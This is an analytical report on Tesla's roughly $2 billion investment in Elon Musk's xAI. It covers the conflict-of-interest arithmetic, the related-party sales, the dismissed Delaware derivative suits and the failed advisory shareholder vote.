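# Tesla's Investment in xAI: The Shareholder Vote, the $2 Billion Purchase and the Conflict-of-Interest Dispute

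## How Tesla, xAI and Elon Musk are connected

Elon Musk has run Tesla, a Nasdaq-listed American maker of electric cars and batteries, since 2008. In March 2023 he founded xAI, an artificial intelligence developer that makes the Grok chatbot. Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI. Musk was chief executive of both companies at the time and owned a much larger share of xAI than of Tesla, so he stood to gain more from terms that favored xAI.

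Tesla now presents itself as an AI company first. Its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, begins its description of the business with driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the Robotaxi ride service launched in June 2025, and Optimus, a humanoid robot in development. It then describes cars and batteries as the operations Tesla means to build on. The wording matters because a chief executive who starts a separate AI company is in a different legal position if he already runs an AI company than if he runs a carmaker.

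Musk's stated goal for xAI was a "truth seeking" AI, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. In the first quarter of that year, SpaceX's AI segment had an operating loss of $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million. It also had $7.7 billion in capital spending, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its June 2026 stock offering. A business that uses cash this quickly needs investors, and Musk already ran a large one, Tesla.

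He has sat on Tesla's board since April 2004 and has been its chief executive since October 2008, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an amendment to the 2025 annual report. He has run SpaceX since May 2002. At xAI he was chief executive and a director from the start, and when xAI merged with X, the social network once named Twitter, he became president, treasurer and chief executive of the new parent company, X.AI Holdings. The main dates, taken from Tesla's amendment where no other source appears, are these:

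- March 2023: Musk founds xAI.
- July 2024: Musk asks X users whether Tesla should invest $5 billion in xAI. Two-thirds of nearly a million responses are in favor, Fortune (2025) reported.
- March 28, 2025: xAI acquires X, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*.
- November 2025: Tesla's shareholders vote on a proposal to invest in xAI.
- January 6, 2026: xAI announces that it has closed a $20 billion funding round, with the chipmaker Nvidia among the investors, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026).
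- January 16, 2026: Tesla agrees to buy about $2 billion of Series E preferred stock, the class of shares that xAI sold in that round.
- February 2, 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI, and Tesla's right to xAI shares becomes a right to SpaceX shares.
- March 12, 2026: Tesla completes the purchase and receives SpaceX common stock.

On May 1, 2026, Tesla held 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, less than 1% of that class of stock. SpaceX went public in June, and its shares closed at $125.33 on August 4 (Michigan Public, *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth*, 2026), making Tesla's holding worth about $2.4 billion. Tesla reported a material unrealized gain on the shares, and its earnings could become more sensitive to SpaceX's share price (Usvyatsky, *Tesla's Investment in SpaceX*, 2026).

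### The legal terms

Most of the law in this dispute fits a small example. Suppose that the chief executive of a delivery company also owns a garage.

He owes the delivery company a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors and officers to act with care and loyalty to the company, putting its interests ahead of their own. When the vans need repairs, he has to pick the garage that suits the delivery company best, even if that garage competes with his own.

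A corporate opportunity is a business opportunity that belongs to a company, so its directors and officers may not take it for themselves. If a landlord offers a delivery company a cheap depot, the chief executive may not quietly rent it for a garage he owns. Hard cases depend on whether the opportunity belonged to the company. The more plausible it is that xAI's kind of AI was part of Tesla's business in March 2023, the stronger the argument that Musk should have offered the venture to Tesla first. How Tesla described itself three years later is only weak evidence on that point. A company can give up this protection, as SpaceX did in the charter it adopted for its stock offering. Under that charter, a director has to offer SpaceX an opportunity only if it came to him expressly and solely in his SpaceX role.

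A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and a person or firm tied to its own directors, officers or large owners. Such deals are legal and often sensible, and the main risk is an unfair price. Tesla's written policy requires the board's audit committee to review any such deal above $120,000. The committee considers, among other things, whether the terms are at least as good for Tesla as those an unrelated party would generally offer.

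Suppose the garage overcharges the delivery company and the company's board does nothing. A shareholder can bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Any damages go to the company, not the shareholder who sued. Tesla shareholders have brought derivative suits over xAI, and Tesla's move to Texas affects where they can bring them.

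The November 2025 Tesla shareholder vote on xAI was advisory. The board would learn what shareholders wanted but would remain free to refuse.

Until February 2026, Musk owed fiduciary duties to both Tesla and xAI, and he could not get the best price for both in a deal between them. Since then he has had the same conflict between Tesla and SpaceX. Companies usually handle such conflicts by leaving the decision to directors who have no stake in the other side. Tesla's board considers seven of its nine members independent, all except Musk and his brother Kimbal. One of the seven, the venture capitalist Ira Ehrenpreis, is also a director of SpaceX and held about 1.4 million of its shares in May 2026, worth about $170 million at the August price.

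### What a shifted dollar is worth to Musk

Musk's conflict of interest depends on how much of each company he owns. Suppose he owns a fraction *t* of Tesla and a fraction *x* of xAI. If one dollar of value moves from Tesla to xAI, his Tesla stake loses *t* dollars and his xAI stake gains *x* dollars, so his net gain is *x* − *t* dollars.

For *t*, Tesla reported 20.3% at the end of 2025. The figure covers 413.2 million shares in Musk's trust and another 304.0 million that he could obtain by exercising stock options within 60 days. For *x*, Forbes put his share of xAI's parent at 49%, according to The Cryptonomist's *xAI funding reshapes Elon Musk’s wealth as $20 billion round lifts valuation* (2026), which appeared three days after Tesla signed its agreement. Nairametrics (2026) gave roughly the same share just after the SpaceX merger, but it too drew on Forbes, so the two reports probably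 amount to one estimate. With these numbers,

*x* − *t* = 0.49 − 0.203 = 0.287.

For each dollar that moved from Tesla to xAI, Musk gained about 29 cents on net and xAI's other owners gained about 51 cents, while Tesla's other shareholders lost about 80 cents.

The result depends on which holdings count as Musk's. The table repeats the calculation with other measures, using the share counts in the Tesla and SpaceX filings.

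| Musk's stakes | *t* | *x* | Gain per dollar shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla shares and exercisable options; xAI before the merger | 20.3% | 49% | 29 cents |
| Tesla shares only, without options; xAI before the merger | 12.8% | 49% | 36 cents |
| Tesla shares, options and the whole 2025 performance award; xAI before the merger | 28.8% | 49% | 20 cents |
| Tesla shares and exercisable options; SpaceX after its stock offering | 20.3% | 42% | 22 cents |

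The performance award in the third row is a grant of 423.7 million restricted Tesla shares, which Musk does not yet control. The fourth row leaves out 1.3 billion restricted SpaceX shares, which vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and, depending on the award, either settles a million people on Mars or builds enormous data centers off Earth. The gain is positive under every measure. It would be negative in the first row only if Forbes had overstated Musk's xAI stake by more than a factor of two.

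If Tesla pays $2 billion for xAI shares worth $2 billion, the trade transfers no value between the companies, and Musk gains nothing from the difference between his stakes in them. If Tesla overpays by $100 million, he gains about $29 million, which is very little compared with the $122 billion at which Forbes valued his xAI stake. The formula gives the direction of his incentive but doesn't show that he acted on it.

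Musk could profit from a decision that destroyed more than half of the value it took from Tesla. Suppose a decision costs Tesla one dollar and benefits xAI by *g* dollars. Musk's share of the gain, *xg*, exceeds his share of the loss, *t*, whenever *g* is above 0.203 / 0.49, or about 41 cents. A joint project that made both companies richer would benefit both Musk and Tesla's other shareholders, and supporters of the investment have this kind of deal in mind.

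Musk's voting power differs between SpaceX and Tesla even more than his ownership does. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk held about 84% of the company's votes after its stock offering. At Tesla, the other shareholders can outvote him.

### The trade between the companies

Tesla was selling batteries to xAI long before it owned any of the company. xAI's data centers use Tesla's Megapacks, which are large lithium-ion storage units for industrial customers and utilities. xAI bought $191 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2024, according to SpaceX. Tesla reported $430.1 million in revenue from xAI for 2025, mostly for Megapacks, and another $78.1 million for January and February 2026.

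SpaceX's figure for xAI's purchases in 2025 is higher, at $506 million. Timing probably explains most of the gap, because xAI may have recorded some batteries when they arrived and Tesla may have recorded the sales a little later. Consistent with this, Tesla's revenue from xAI for 2025 and the first two months of 2026 totals $508 million. Purchases have continued since the merger, including $269 million of Megapacks in April 2026.

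The batteries Tesla sold to xAI in 2025 cost Tesla $285 million, Fortune reported, which left a gross profit of about $145 million, or a third of the revenue. That margin does not rule out a discount. The direct test would be to compare xAI's price with what an unrelated buyer paid for similar equipment at the same time. A 10% discount on a fair price of $430 million would have shifted $43 million from Tesla to xAI, and Musk's net gain would have been about $12 million.

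SpaceX also became a large Tesla customer. Its purchases from Tesla rose from $4 million in 2024 to $147 million in 2025. It spent $131 million of the 2025 total on Cybertrucks, Tesla's electric pickup, at the manufacturer's suggested retail price. Charging full price protects Tesla's shareholders, but SpaceX's shareholders could question whether the company needed that many pickups.

Tesla spent about $19 million with xAI, X and SpaceX in 2025, compared with the roughly $573 million it took in from xAI and SpaceX. Its spending consisted of about $4.0 million under agreements with xAI, $3.3 million for advertising on X, $11.4 million under agreements with SpaceX and $0.4 million for the use of a SpaceX aircraft. Tesla was overwhelmingly the seller in this ordinary trade, which gives critics little to object to unless the prices were wrong.

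Grok is harder to value. Tesla has built the chatbot into its cars, which Fortune called a clear use case for a link between the companies, while noting that the conflict of interest remained. Tesla gets a feature it did not have to develop, and xAI gets access to drivers, who may become regular users. If the $4.0 million covers everything Tesla paid xAI in 2025, Grok cost Tesla almost nothing in cash. That could mean that xAI supplied a valuable feature cheaply or that Tesla gave away a valuable sales channel, and the payments alone don't show which.

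The same difficulty applies on a larger scale to Tesla and SpaceX's joint chip-making venture, Terafab, and their joint AI software venture, Macrohard. Electrek (2026) found in SpaceX's filing that both projects were at a very early stage, with no financial terms, intellectual property rights or binding commitments settled. Until the companies agree on who pays and who owns the results, nobody can say whether value will move from Tesla to SpaceX or the other way.

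The dispute over xAI is mostly about opportunities and resources that were never invoiced. Critics argue that Musk built xAI on a business opportunity and resources, including AI chips, that belonged to Tesla, and that Tesla's shareholders then paid for a small piece of what should have been theirs. Defenders argue that xAI was a separate business that Musk was free to start, and that owning part of it lets Tesla's shareholders profit from technology Tesla needs.

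## The case that xAI was built at Tesla's expense

Musk's critics say he took chips, engineers and data from Tesla for his private companies. These complaints are fairly small, and some are well documented. The critics also claim that xAI should have belonged to Tesla from the start, which is a far bigger accusation and much harder to prove.

### The Nvidia chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized processors, and in 2023 developers were competing for Nvidia's best one, the H100. In June 2024 CNBC reported that, according to an Nvidia memo from December 2023, Musk was redirecting to X 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June. Malik (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Musk asks Nvidia to ship AI chips booked for Tesla to X*, that the swap delayed more than $500 million of Tesla's processors by months.

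CNBC reported that Musk wanted Nvidia to put X and xAI ahead of Tesla. The 12,000 chips in the memo were for X, which did not merge with xAI until March 2025, so the memo is only indirect evidence about how Musk built xAI.

Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on and that they would have sat in a warehouse. He added that an extension of Tesla's Texas factory was almost ready and would house 50,000 H100s, according to the technology site Mezha. Electrek (2024), which was otherwise critical of him, offers some support for this, having already learned from its sources that Tesla's big computing cluster in Texas was behind schedule and would not be ready until August.

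Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024), a Massachusetts Democrat, called Musk's explanation "blatantly contradictory" in a letter to Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm. In 2023 Musk had told shareholders that Tesla would take Nvidia's hardware as fast as Nvidia could deliver it. In April 2024 he said that Tesla would go from 35,000 Nvidia chips to 85,000 by the end of the year. The April target is consistent with his explanation, because Tesla could want 50,000 more chips by December, the number the Texas extension was supposed to hold, without having room for 12,000 in January. The 2023 remark is harder to reconcile with chips sitting in a warehouse. Musk also didn't mention the swap on the April earnings call, as Automotive Dive noted, so shareholders learned of it from the press.

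Tesla was still due to receive 12,000 chips, so it lost the use of them for a few months. If an H100 loses its value evenly over four years and Tesla could have put all 12,000 to work immediately, a one-month delay on a $500 million order would cost about $10 million and a six-month delay about $63 million. The cost of the swap would fall between those figures, because X's replacement chips were due partly in January and partly in June. This estimate leaves out any delay to Tesla's self-driving software or robots, which could have cost much more, but if Musk was right about the warehouse, Tesla lost almost nothing.

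Even then, Tesla gave up an early place in a long queue. A chief executive with no interest in X would probably have asked X to pay for it, but the passage CNBC quoted describes a swap of orders without payment. Critics can also ask why Tesla had no room, since Musk was responsible for its construction schedule while also trying to get Nvidia chips for an xAI cluster that he wanted to be the largest in the world.

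### Engineers, data and the demand for 25%

The shareholders who sued over xAI in June 2024 said at least 11 Tesla employees had moved to xAI, according to National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*. The best-known was Ethan Knight, a machine learning scientist. Musk said Knight had been planning to join OpenAI, in which case Tesla would have lost him anyway. Musk had also said that some of the world's best AI engineers would join a startup but not a large, established company like Tesla.

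That is a reasonable defense of hiring people from outside Tesla, but it does not explain hiring Tesla's own employees. Tesla could expect its chief executive to try to keep them, but Musk owned much of the company recruiting them. Losing eleven engineers would still be a small loss unless they were unusually important, which is possible in a field where a few researchers can matter a great deal.

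The charge about data is the weakest. The shareholders alleged, "on information and belief", that Musk had already used Tesla's data at xAI without proper payment or intended to do so. Lawyers use that phrase for things they suspect but cannot yet document, and the wording leaves open whether any data had moved. Warren added that some investors in xAI expected Tesla's data to give it an advantage, which suggests a possible motive for Musk to share the data but isn't evidence that he shared it.

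In January 2024, ten months after founding xAI, Musk threatened to build AI products outside Tesla unless his control of the company rose to at least 25%, The Decoder reported. He owned about 13% at the time. Executives may bargain for more stock and resign if they don't get it, so the objection depends on whether the AI work already belonged to Tesla. If it did, Musk had no right to withhold it. Otherwise, he was making an aggressive but ordinary pay demand. Tesla has since gone a long way toward meeting that demand with a 2025 performance award that could take him above 25%.

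Shareholders also complain about the time Musk has given to X and xAI. At a court hearing in October 2025, their lawyer John Nicolaou said those hours were worth billions of dollars to Tesla, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction* (2025). Musk and the directors answered that Tesla's shares had done extremely well under him. The shares might still have done better with more of his attention, but their strong performance makes any such loss very hard to measure. The directors' lawyer, Boris Feldman, warned that allowing such claims would turn the court into a "corporate nanny".

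In a letter dated August 8, 2024, Warren asked Tesla's board ten questions based on these complaints. They included whether the directors had investigated the chip swap, how many Tesla employees Musk had used for xAI's benefit, and how those employees were reimbursed. She also quoted Denholm as saying "it's not true" about the chips, two days after Musk had publicly explained why he moved them. If Denholm meant the swap itself, either she didn't know what her chief executive had done or she was defending him by denying something he had already acknowledged. The letter is most useful on the board's oversight. Its evidence about Tesla's losses comes from press reports and the shareholders' complaint, so it does not corroborate either.

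### Whether xAI should have belonged to Tesla

Two derivative suits in Delaware, where Tesla was then incorporated, concerned xAI. The suits partly overlapped, according to *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery opinion that dismissed both.

The Employees' Retirement System of Rhode Island, a public pension fund, filed a 250-page complaint on June 10, 2024. It accused Musk of taking a corporate opportunity by founding and investing in xAI, and of using Tesla employees at Twitter and xAI. Much of the complaint covered other matters, including his sales of Tesla stock and his tweets.

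The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual shareholders sued three days later. Their 76-page complaint, the one that raised the chips and the data, was almost entirely about xAI. They called it "preposterous" that the head of a public company could start a competitor and divert talent and resources to it with his board's evident approval, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024).

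The plaintiffs wanted Musk to hand his xAI shares to Tesla, according to *xAI-Tesla 'Digital Optimus' Deal Could Sink Musk in Court* (2026), a post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. Forbes valued those shares at $122 billion, nearly 2,000 times the highest estimate above for the chip delay. Almost all the money at stake in the suits therefore depends on the claim that xAI was an opportunity that belonged to Tesla.

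In April 2025, Musk and the directors asked the court to dismiss the suits. They argued that the shareholders had not shown that Tesla had any "legitimate interest" in developing an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025). They said the remaining charges concerned routine business decisions that had produced "no unfair profit".

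Delaware courts generally consider whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest or expectation in it, and whether taking it put the executive in conflict with his duties. The conflict is the easiest to show here, since Tesla and xAI wanted the same chips and engineers. The two sides disagree most about the line of business, and a lot depends on how broadly a court describes the opportunity. In March 2023 Tesla was training large neural networks to drive cars, not selling a chatbot, but it could plausibly have gone on to train language models.

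Shareholders can cite Musk's own words to support their case. In January 2024 he wrote that Tesla was "an AI/robotics company" that many people mistook for a car company. But he wrote this after founding xAI, and he could have meant only driving software and robots.

The events of 2018 are better evidence because they came first. Musk left OpenAI's board that year and later explained that Tesla had begun competing with OpenAI for the same people. OpenAI's leaders have said that he first tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla, then planned to build a rival inside Tesla to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. If that is accurate, Musk once thought general AI research belonged at Tesla. But OpenAI published its account in March 2024, during a bitter dispute with Musk, and a plan from 2018 does not prove that Tesla still expected to do such research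 five years later.

A fair estimate of what Tesla's shareholders lost would also have to subtract what they would have spent on xAI. Tesla could probably have paid for a small AI laboratory in 2023, but by early 2026 xAI needed billions of dollars a quarter. Had xAI been a Tesla subsidiary, Tesla's shareholders would have owned more of it, but they would also have borne much more of its cost, through lower profits or dilution from new shares.

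On March 11, 2026, Musk announced a joint Tesla-xAI project, called Digital Optimus or Macrohard, that may have made his defense harder. The software agent operates a computer much like an office worker. A Tesla-built model reacts to the last five seconds of screen video and of keyboard and mouse activity, while xAI's Grok directs the overall task. The agent runs on Tesla's AI4 chip and xAI's Nvidia servers. Musk described the project as part of Tesla's agreement to invest in xAI, according to Reuters' *Musk unveils joint Tesla-xAI project 'Macrohard', eyes software disruption* (2026).

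Tesla had also been developing its own agent. Knobloch's *Macrohard* recounts a Business Insider report that xAI's Macrohard project had stalled and that some of its work and computing capacity would go to Tesla's Autopilot team. So by 2026 both companies were building software that could do office work, and they could move that work from one company to the other. This makes it hard to describe xAI as merely a chatbot company in a field unrelated to Tesla's.

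Basenor's post went further and treated the announcement as almost an admission. That seems too strong, since the project came three years after Musk founded xAI. The announcement also helps Musk in one respect, because it shows two companies with different skills cooperating under a contract, with resources moving from xAI to Tesla. The announcement somewhat weakens the chatbot argument, and the events of 2018 probably weaken it more.

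### Why the Delaware court dismissed the suits

No court has decided whether any of these charges are true. On April 13, 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed both xAI suits, along with a third suit about Musk's stock sales, because she concluded they belonged in Texas.

Musk moved Tesla out of Delaware after a judge there voided his $56 billion pay package in January 2024. On April 17, Tesla announced that shareholders would vote on reincorporating in Texas, with a new bylaw requiring derivative suits to be filed in Texas courts instead of in Delaware, as the old one required. Shareholders filed the three suits between May 24 and June 13, the last one hours before the vote. Holders of 63% of Tesla's outstanding shares approved the move and the new bylaw.

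The defendants gave several reasons for dismissal, and David started with the bylaw. The shareholders argued that the proper court depends on the facts on the day of filing, when the Delaware bylaw was still in force. David answered that their main cases applied a federal law on transfers between federal courts, which was irrelevant here. She cited three decisions in which courts in California and Massachusetts had enforced bylaws that companies adopted after shareholders sued. She reasoned that shareholders have no permanent right to a particular court because they buy their stock knowing that the bylaws can change.

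The timing also helped Tesla. The company announced the bylaw before anyone sued, and the bylaw took effect before the defendants appeared in court. Even the defendants agreed that it might be wrong to enforce a new bylaw after the parties had spent time and money on a case.

The shareholders also cited two Delaware statutes. One preserves a company's existing obligations when it leaves the state. David held that Tesla had no lasting obligation to litigate in Delaware, and that changing the court did not change the law that applied. Tesla conceded that Delaware law governs the merits of claims about events before the move. The other statute prevents Delaware corporations from adopting bylaws that bar these suits from Delaware's courts. David held that it did not apply because Tesla was no longer a Delaware corporation when it adopted the Texas bylaw.

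The shareholders' last argument was that applying the bylaw in this case would be unjust. They said that Tesla had misled voters about the move to Texas and that Texas law was worse for investors. David replied that they had not accused Tesla of misleading anyone about the bylaw itself, and that she would not judge whether Texas or Delaware had the better law. Her rejection of this argument ended the case, so she did not rule on the claims about the chips, the engineers or the ownership of xAI.

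Law professors disagreed about the result in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). Jessica Erickson of the University of Richmond worried that a company facing a damaging request for documents could now reincorporate before shareholders had time to sue. Lawrence Hamermesh of Widener University thought judges could stop such maneuvers. He also thought Tesla had moved because Musk was angry about his pay, not to escape these suits.

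### The Texas ownership threshold

The change of court could matter much more than David's opinion suggests. Texas now lets companies limit derivative suits to investors who own at least 3% of the stock, and Tesla has adopted that threshold, according to Bloomberg Law. Tesla's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) gives 3,755,723,871 shares outstanding on April 16, so an investor would need about 112.7 million of them.

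Bloomberg Law reported that only Musk owns that much. This may be slightly overstated, since large index-fund managers such as Vanguard have also reported holdings above 3%. But they invest for their clients and very rarely bring such suits, so in practice Musk would be the investor best able to sue over his own conduct.

It is unclear whether the threshold would block these suits. A Texas court would apply Delaware law to the substance of the claims and Texas law to procedure, and nobody seems to know whether the 3% rule is substantive or procedural. Hamermesh declined to predict the answer. Christine Hurt of Southern Methodist University pointed out that the shareholders could hardly have foreseen the rule, which nobody proposed until almost a year after they sued. She thought this might have mattered to David, who relied on Tesla's advance notice of the Texas bylaw, but that a Texas judge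 might see it differently.

The shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on May 13, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). The appeal still appears to be pending in early December. If the shareholders win, the suits will go back to the Court of Chancery, where the defendants can still argue that the shareholders should have asked Tesla's board to sue Musk before doing it themselves.

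## The case for investing, and what shareholders voted on

Some Tesla shareholders were suing to take xAI away from Musk, while others wanted Tesla to buy a stake in it. Both groups thought Tesla's shareholders should own part of xAI, but they disagreed about whether Tesla should have to pay for it.

In July 2024, a month after the suits, Musk polled X users on whether Tesla should invest $5 billion in xAI, and respondents supported the idea by about two to one. Anyone with an X account could answer, including people who owned no Tesla stock, and answers were not weighted by shares held. Musk's followers are also probably fonder of him than most investors are. A vote by share could therefore easily come out differently.

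A year later, individual shareholders began asking for a real vote. In July 2025 Tesla said it had received several proposals about xAI, the financial news site Benzinga reported. Tesla said it would include one in its proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on, and invited whoever had filed first to attend the meeting in person. Musk had written that month, "If it was up to me, Tesla would have invested in xAI long ago," as quoted by Molla in *Tesla shareholders support Musk much more than Musk's xAI*.

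Shareholders voted on Proposal Seven, submitted by shareholder Stephen Hawk. It asked the board to approve buying a stake in xAI but left the size and structure of the deal to the directors, according to a database entry from PRI, an investor network that tracks shareholder proposals. Shareholders who voted for it therefore endorsed investing in xAI without approving a price or other terms.

### The arguments for a stake

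Hawk argued that xAI's expertise would help Tesla with self-driving cars and robots, and he pointed to Grok's arrival in Tesla's cars as an early benefit. But Tesla had obtained Grok without owning any of xAI, and it could buy more of xAI's technology the same way. A small stake would give Tesla no power to insist on better terms. A stake might still make cooperation easier, because Tesla's directors might be more willing to share data or engineering work with xAI if Tesla received some of the resulting profit.

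Hawk's other argument was that Tesla's shareholders would share in xAI's growth. This appealed to small investors, who couldn't buy stock in a private company like xAI. But Tesla is so large that a $5 billion investment would not have changed much either way for someone who owned Tesla stock mainly to profit from AI. If the stake had grown tenfold, the gain would have been $45 billion, or about 3.5% of Tesla's market value of $1.3 trillion at the end of 2024. Losing the whole investment would have cost about 0.4% of that value.

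Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, made a broader case after the vote, which he called a missed opportunity. According to Molla, he thought investors did not understand how important xAI was to Tesla. He said the two companies' data, software, hardware and manufacturing fed into one another, and he expected this to become more obvious as AI moved into physical machines. He may well be right about the technology, but it doesn't follow that Tesla has to own xAI stock to benefit. If Tesla's success depends so heavily on another company that Musk controls, shareholders also have reason to worry about how he divides the gains between the two.

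This case is in some tension with Musk's defense in court, which depended on the companies being different enough that xAI did not belong to Tesla. Supporters of the investment needed them to be close enough for Tesla to gain from owning part of xAI. Both positions can be true, since an airline and an engine maker depend on each other but are still separate businesses.

### Why the board took no position

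In a Bloomberg interview on September 12, 2025, which Tesla filed as *Schedule 14A* (2025), Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said that AI was a range of technologies and that Tesla's work was "quite different to what xAI does". She said xAI was working on large language models and fundamental problems in AI, while Tesla was putting AI into physical products so that a car or an Optimus robot could see its surroundings and act on them. The proxy statement made the same distinction between xAI's language models and Tesla's real-world applications, such as autonomous driving and robots.

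She also said that Musk's work outside Tesla's mission helped Tesla by giving it resources and keeping him motivated. She was speaking generally about his other companies, and acknowledged that the idea sounded "perverse". Applied to xAI, it would be a reason to let Musk run the company, but not for Tesla to invest in it.

Denholm said the board made no recommendation because it wanted to hear what shareholders thought. Molla says the board wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, because Musk ran both companies. Both explanations could be true. The proxy statement said an investment in xAI would probably be a related-party transaction. Directors who had already urged shareholders to support one would have looked less independent when they reviewed it.

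Still, the board's silence on the xAI proposal was fairly favorable, given that it opposed all seven other shareholder proposals on the ballot. The board also did not rule out investing if shareholders voted no. When the interviewer asked Denholm about that possibility, she did not answer directly.

Most of the shareholders voting on the investment had never seen xAI's accounts, and the board had little information to offer them. Denholm told The Wall Street Journal that the board had not looked at xAI's finances or done any due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before investing.

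### The advice from Glass Lewis

Large investors often rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. In *Proxy Paper Tesla, Inc* (2025), Glass Lewis, one of the biggest of these firms, advised voting against the proposal. It argued that directors should make this decision because they have inside information and owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders, while shareholders lack that information and owe one another no such duty. It did not necessarily object to the investment itself.

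Glass Lewis put the burden on the proposal's supporters to show that the board's judgment was wrong. That standard fits this case badly, because the board had not given a judgment and the proposal left the amount and form of the investment to the directors. The firm also treated Denholm's comments about the small overlap between the companies as skepticism about investing. That goes further than she said, since a company can make a good investment in a business quite unlike its own.

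Its concern about accountability was more persuasive. If the board relied heavily on a yes-or-no vote, directors could later defend a bad deal by saying shareholders had wanted it. That would be especially convenient for Tesla's directors, because the company's 3% ownership threshold already protects them from most derivative suits.

### The count

Shareholders voted on November 6, 2025. The next day, Tesla reported in a regulatory filing that 1.06 billion votes were cast for the proposal and 916.3 million against, with more than 473 million abstentions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn't Approve of Investment in Musk's xAI* (2025). Blockchain News, a cryptocurrency and AI site, relayed more exact figures from a post by the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt, with 1,058,999,435 votes for, 916,321,296 against and 302,456,274 broker non-votes. Broker non-votes are shares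 represented at the meeting by brokers who could not vote them on the proposal because the owners had given no instructions.

The level of support depends on which shares go into the total:

| Shares included in the total | Total, in millions | Share voting for |
|---|---|---|
| For and against | 1,975.3 | 53.6% |
| For, against and abstaining | 2,448 | 43.3% |
| The same, plus broker non-votes | 2,751 | 38.5% |
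| All Tesla shares outstanding | 3,325.2 | 31.8% |

Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, so the outcome depends on the figures in the second row. Broker non-votes do not count because nobody could vote those shares on the proposal. The proposal needed slightly more than 1,224 million votes in favor to pass and fell about 165 million short. It would have passed if a little over a third of the abstaining shares had been voted for it.

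Counting abstentions as votes against is stricter than comparing only the votes for and against, but it is reasonable. A shareholder who abstains has declined to ask the board for anything, and a proposal needs the support of most of the shares that could have been voted on it. The drawback is that the rule treats shareholders who were undecided, or who thought the board should choose, the same as those who opposed the investment.

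By any of these measures, the xAI proposal had far less support than Musk's 2025 performance award. Molla reports that nearly 70% of the shares at the same meeting supported the award, against 38% for the proposal. Many shareholders were evidently willing to promise Musk an enormous amount of Tesla stock but not to ask Tesla to invest in xAI.

The proposal also drew more than twice as many abstentions as any other on the ballot. The board's neutrality probably explains part of this, since a fund manager with no advice from the directors and no access to xAI's accounts could sensibly abstain. Musk's own shares might account for much of the rest.

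### How Musk's shares could change the result

How Musk voted on Proposal Seven does not seem to be public. He had about 413.2 million shares, not counting options. If he voted all of them for the proposal, they made up 39% of its support. For each way he could have voted, the next table subtracts his shares to show the result among Tesla's other shareholders.

| If Musk's 413.2 million shares were | Others for | Others against | Others abstaining | Support, for and against only | Support, counting abstentions |
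|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for | 645.8 million | 916.3 million | 473 million | 41.3% | 31.7% |
| Marked as abstaining | 1,059.0 million | 916.3 million | 60 million | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| Not voted at all | 1,059.0 million | 916.3 million | 473 million | 53.6% | 43.3% |

In the first case, the other shareholders clearly rejected the investment, and only Musk's votes put the supporters ahead. In the second, the holders of most other shares supported it, even with abstentions counted as votes against, and the proposal failed only because Musk abstained.

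Musk could plausibly have voted for the proposal or abstained. Voting for it would fit his statement that he would have invested long ago, and abstaining would fit his remark that the decision was not up to him. The jump in abstentions is some evidence that he abstained, but other large shareholders could have caused it. The index-fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock together held about 457 million shares, almost as many as abstained, though there is no evidence that either abstained.

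Musk's exact voting power is also uncertain. Glass Lewis put his stake at 15.3%, or about 509 million shares, but that figure measures economic interest and may include shares he could not yet vote. If he could vote all of them, he could not have abstained with his whole stake, because only 473 million shares abstained. If he voted all of them for the proposal, support among the other shareholders falls to 37.5% of their votes for and against.

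Tesla could settle this by publishing the result without Musk's shares. It did so in 2024, when shareholders ratified his 2018 pay package, reporting that about 72% of the votes were in favor, excluding the shares of Musk and his brother Kimbal. A similar figure for Proposal Seven would be the best available measure of what shareholders without a large stake in xAI wanted.

### Whether shareholders asked for the investment

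Tesla did not treat the proposal as approved and said it would "examine next steps" in light of the votes, including the high number of abstentions. Ten weeks later it agreed to invest about $2 billion without holding another vote. The board could do this because the November vote was advisory.

Musk later said that Tesla was doing what shareholders had asked, which is wrong as a claim about shareholders in general. Less than a third of Tesla's shares supported the proposal, and it failed under the company's own rule, although more shares were voted for it than against it. Some shareholders had asked for the investment, including Hawk and the others who submitted proposals in July 2025. If Musk voted for the proposal, the request he cited was also partly his own. Even the shareholders who supported it had not seen a price, so the vote doesn't show whether they would have accepted the terms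 Tesla agreed to in January.

Shareholders did not approve the proposal, though figures from two sources could suggest otherwise. PRI lists 53.61% of votes in favor, but that percentage leaves out abstentions, which Tesla's rule includes in the total. Blockchain News correctly says that the proposal failed, but it drops a digit from the number of abstentions, giving 47,307,320. Under Tesla's rule, that number would put support at 52.4%, enough for the proposal to pass.

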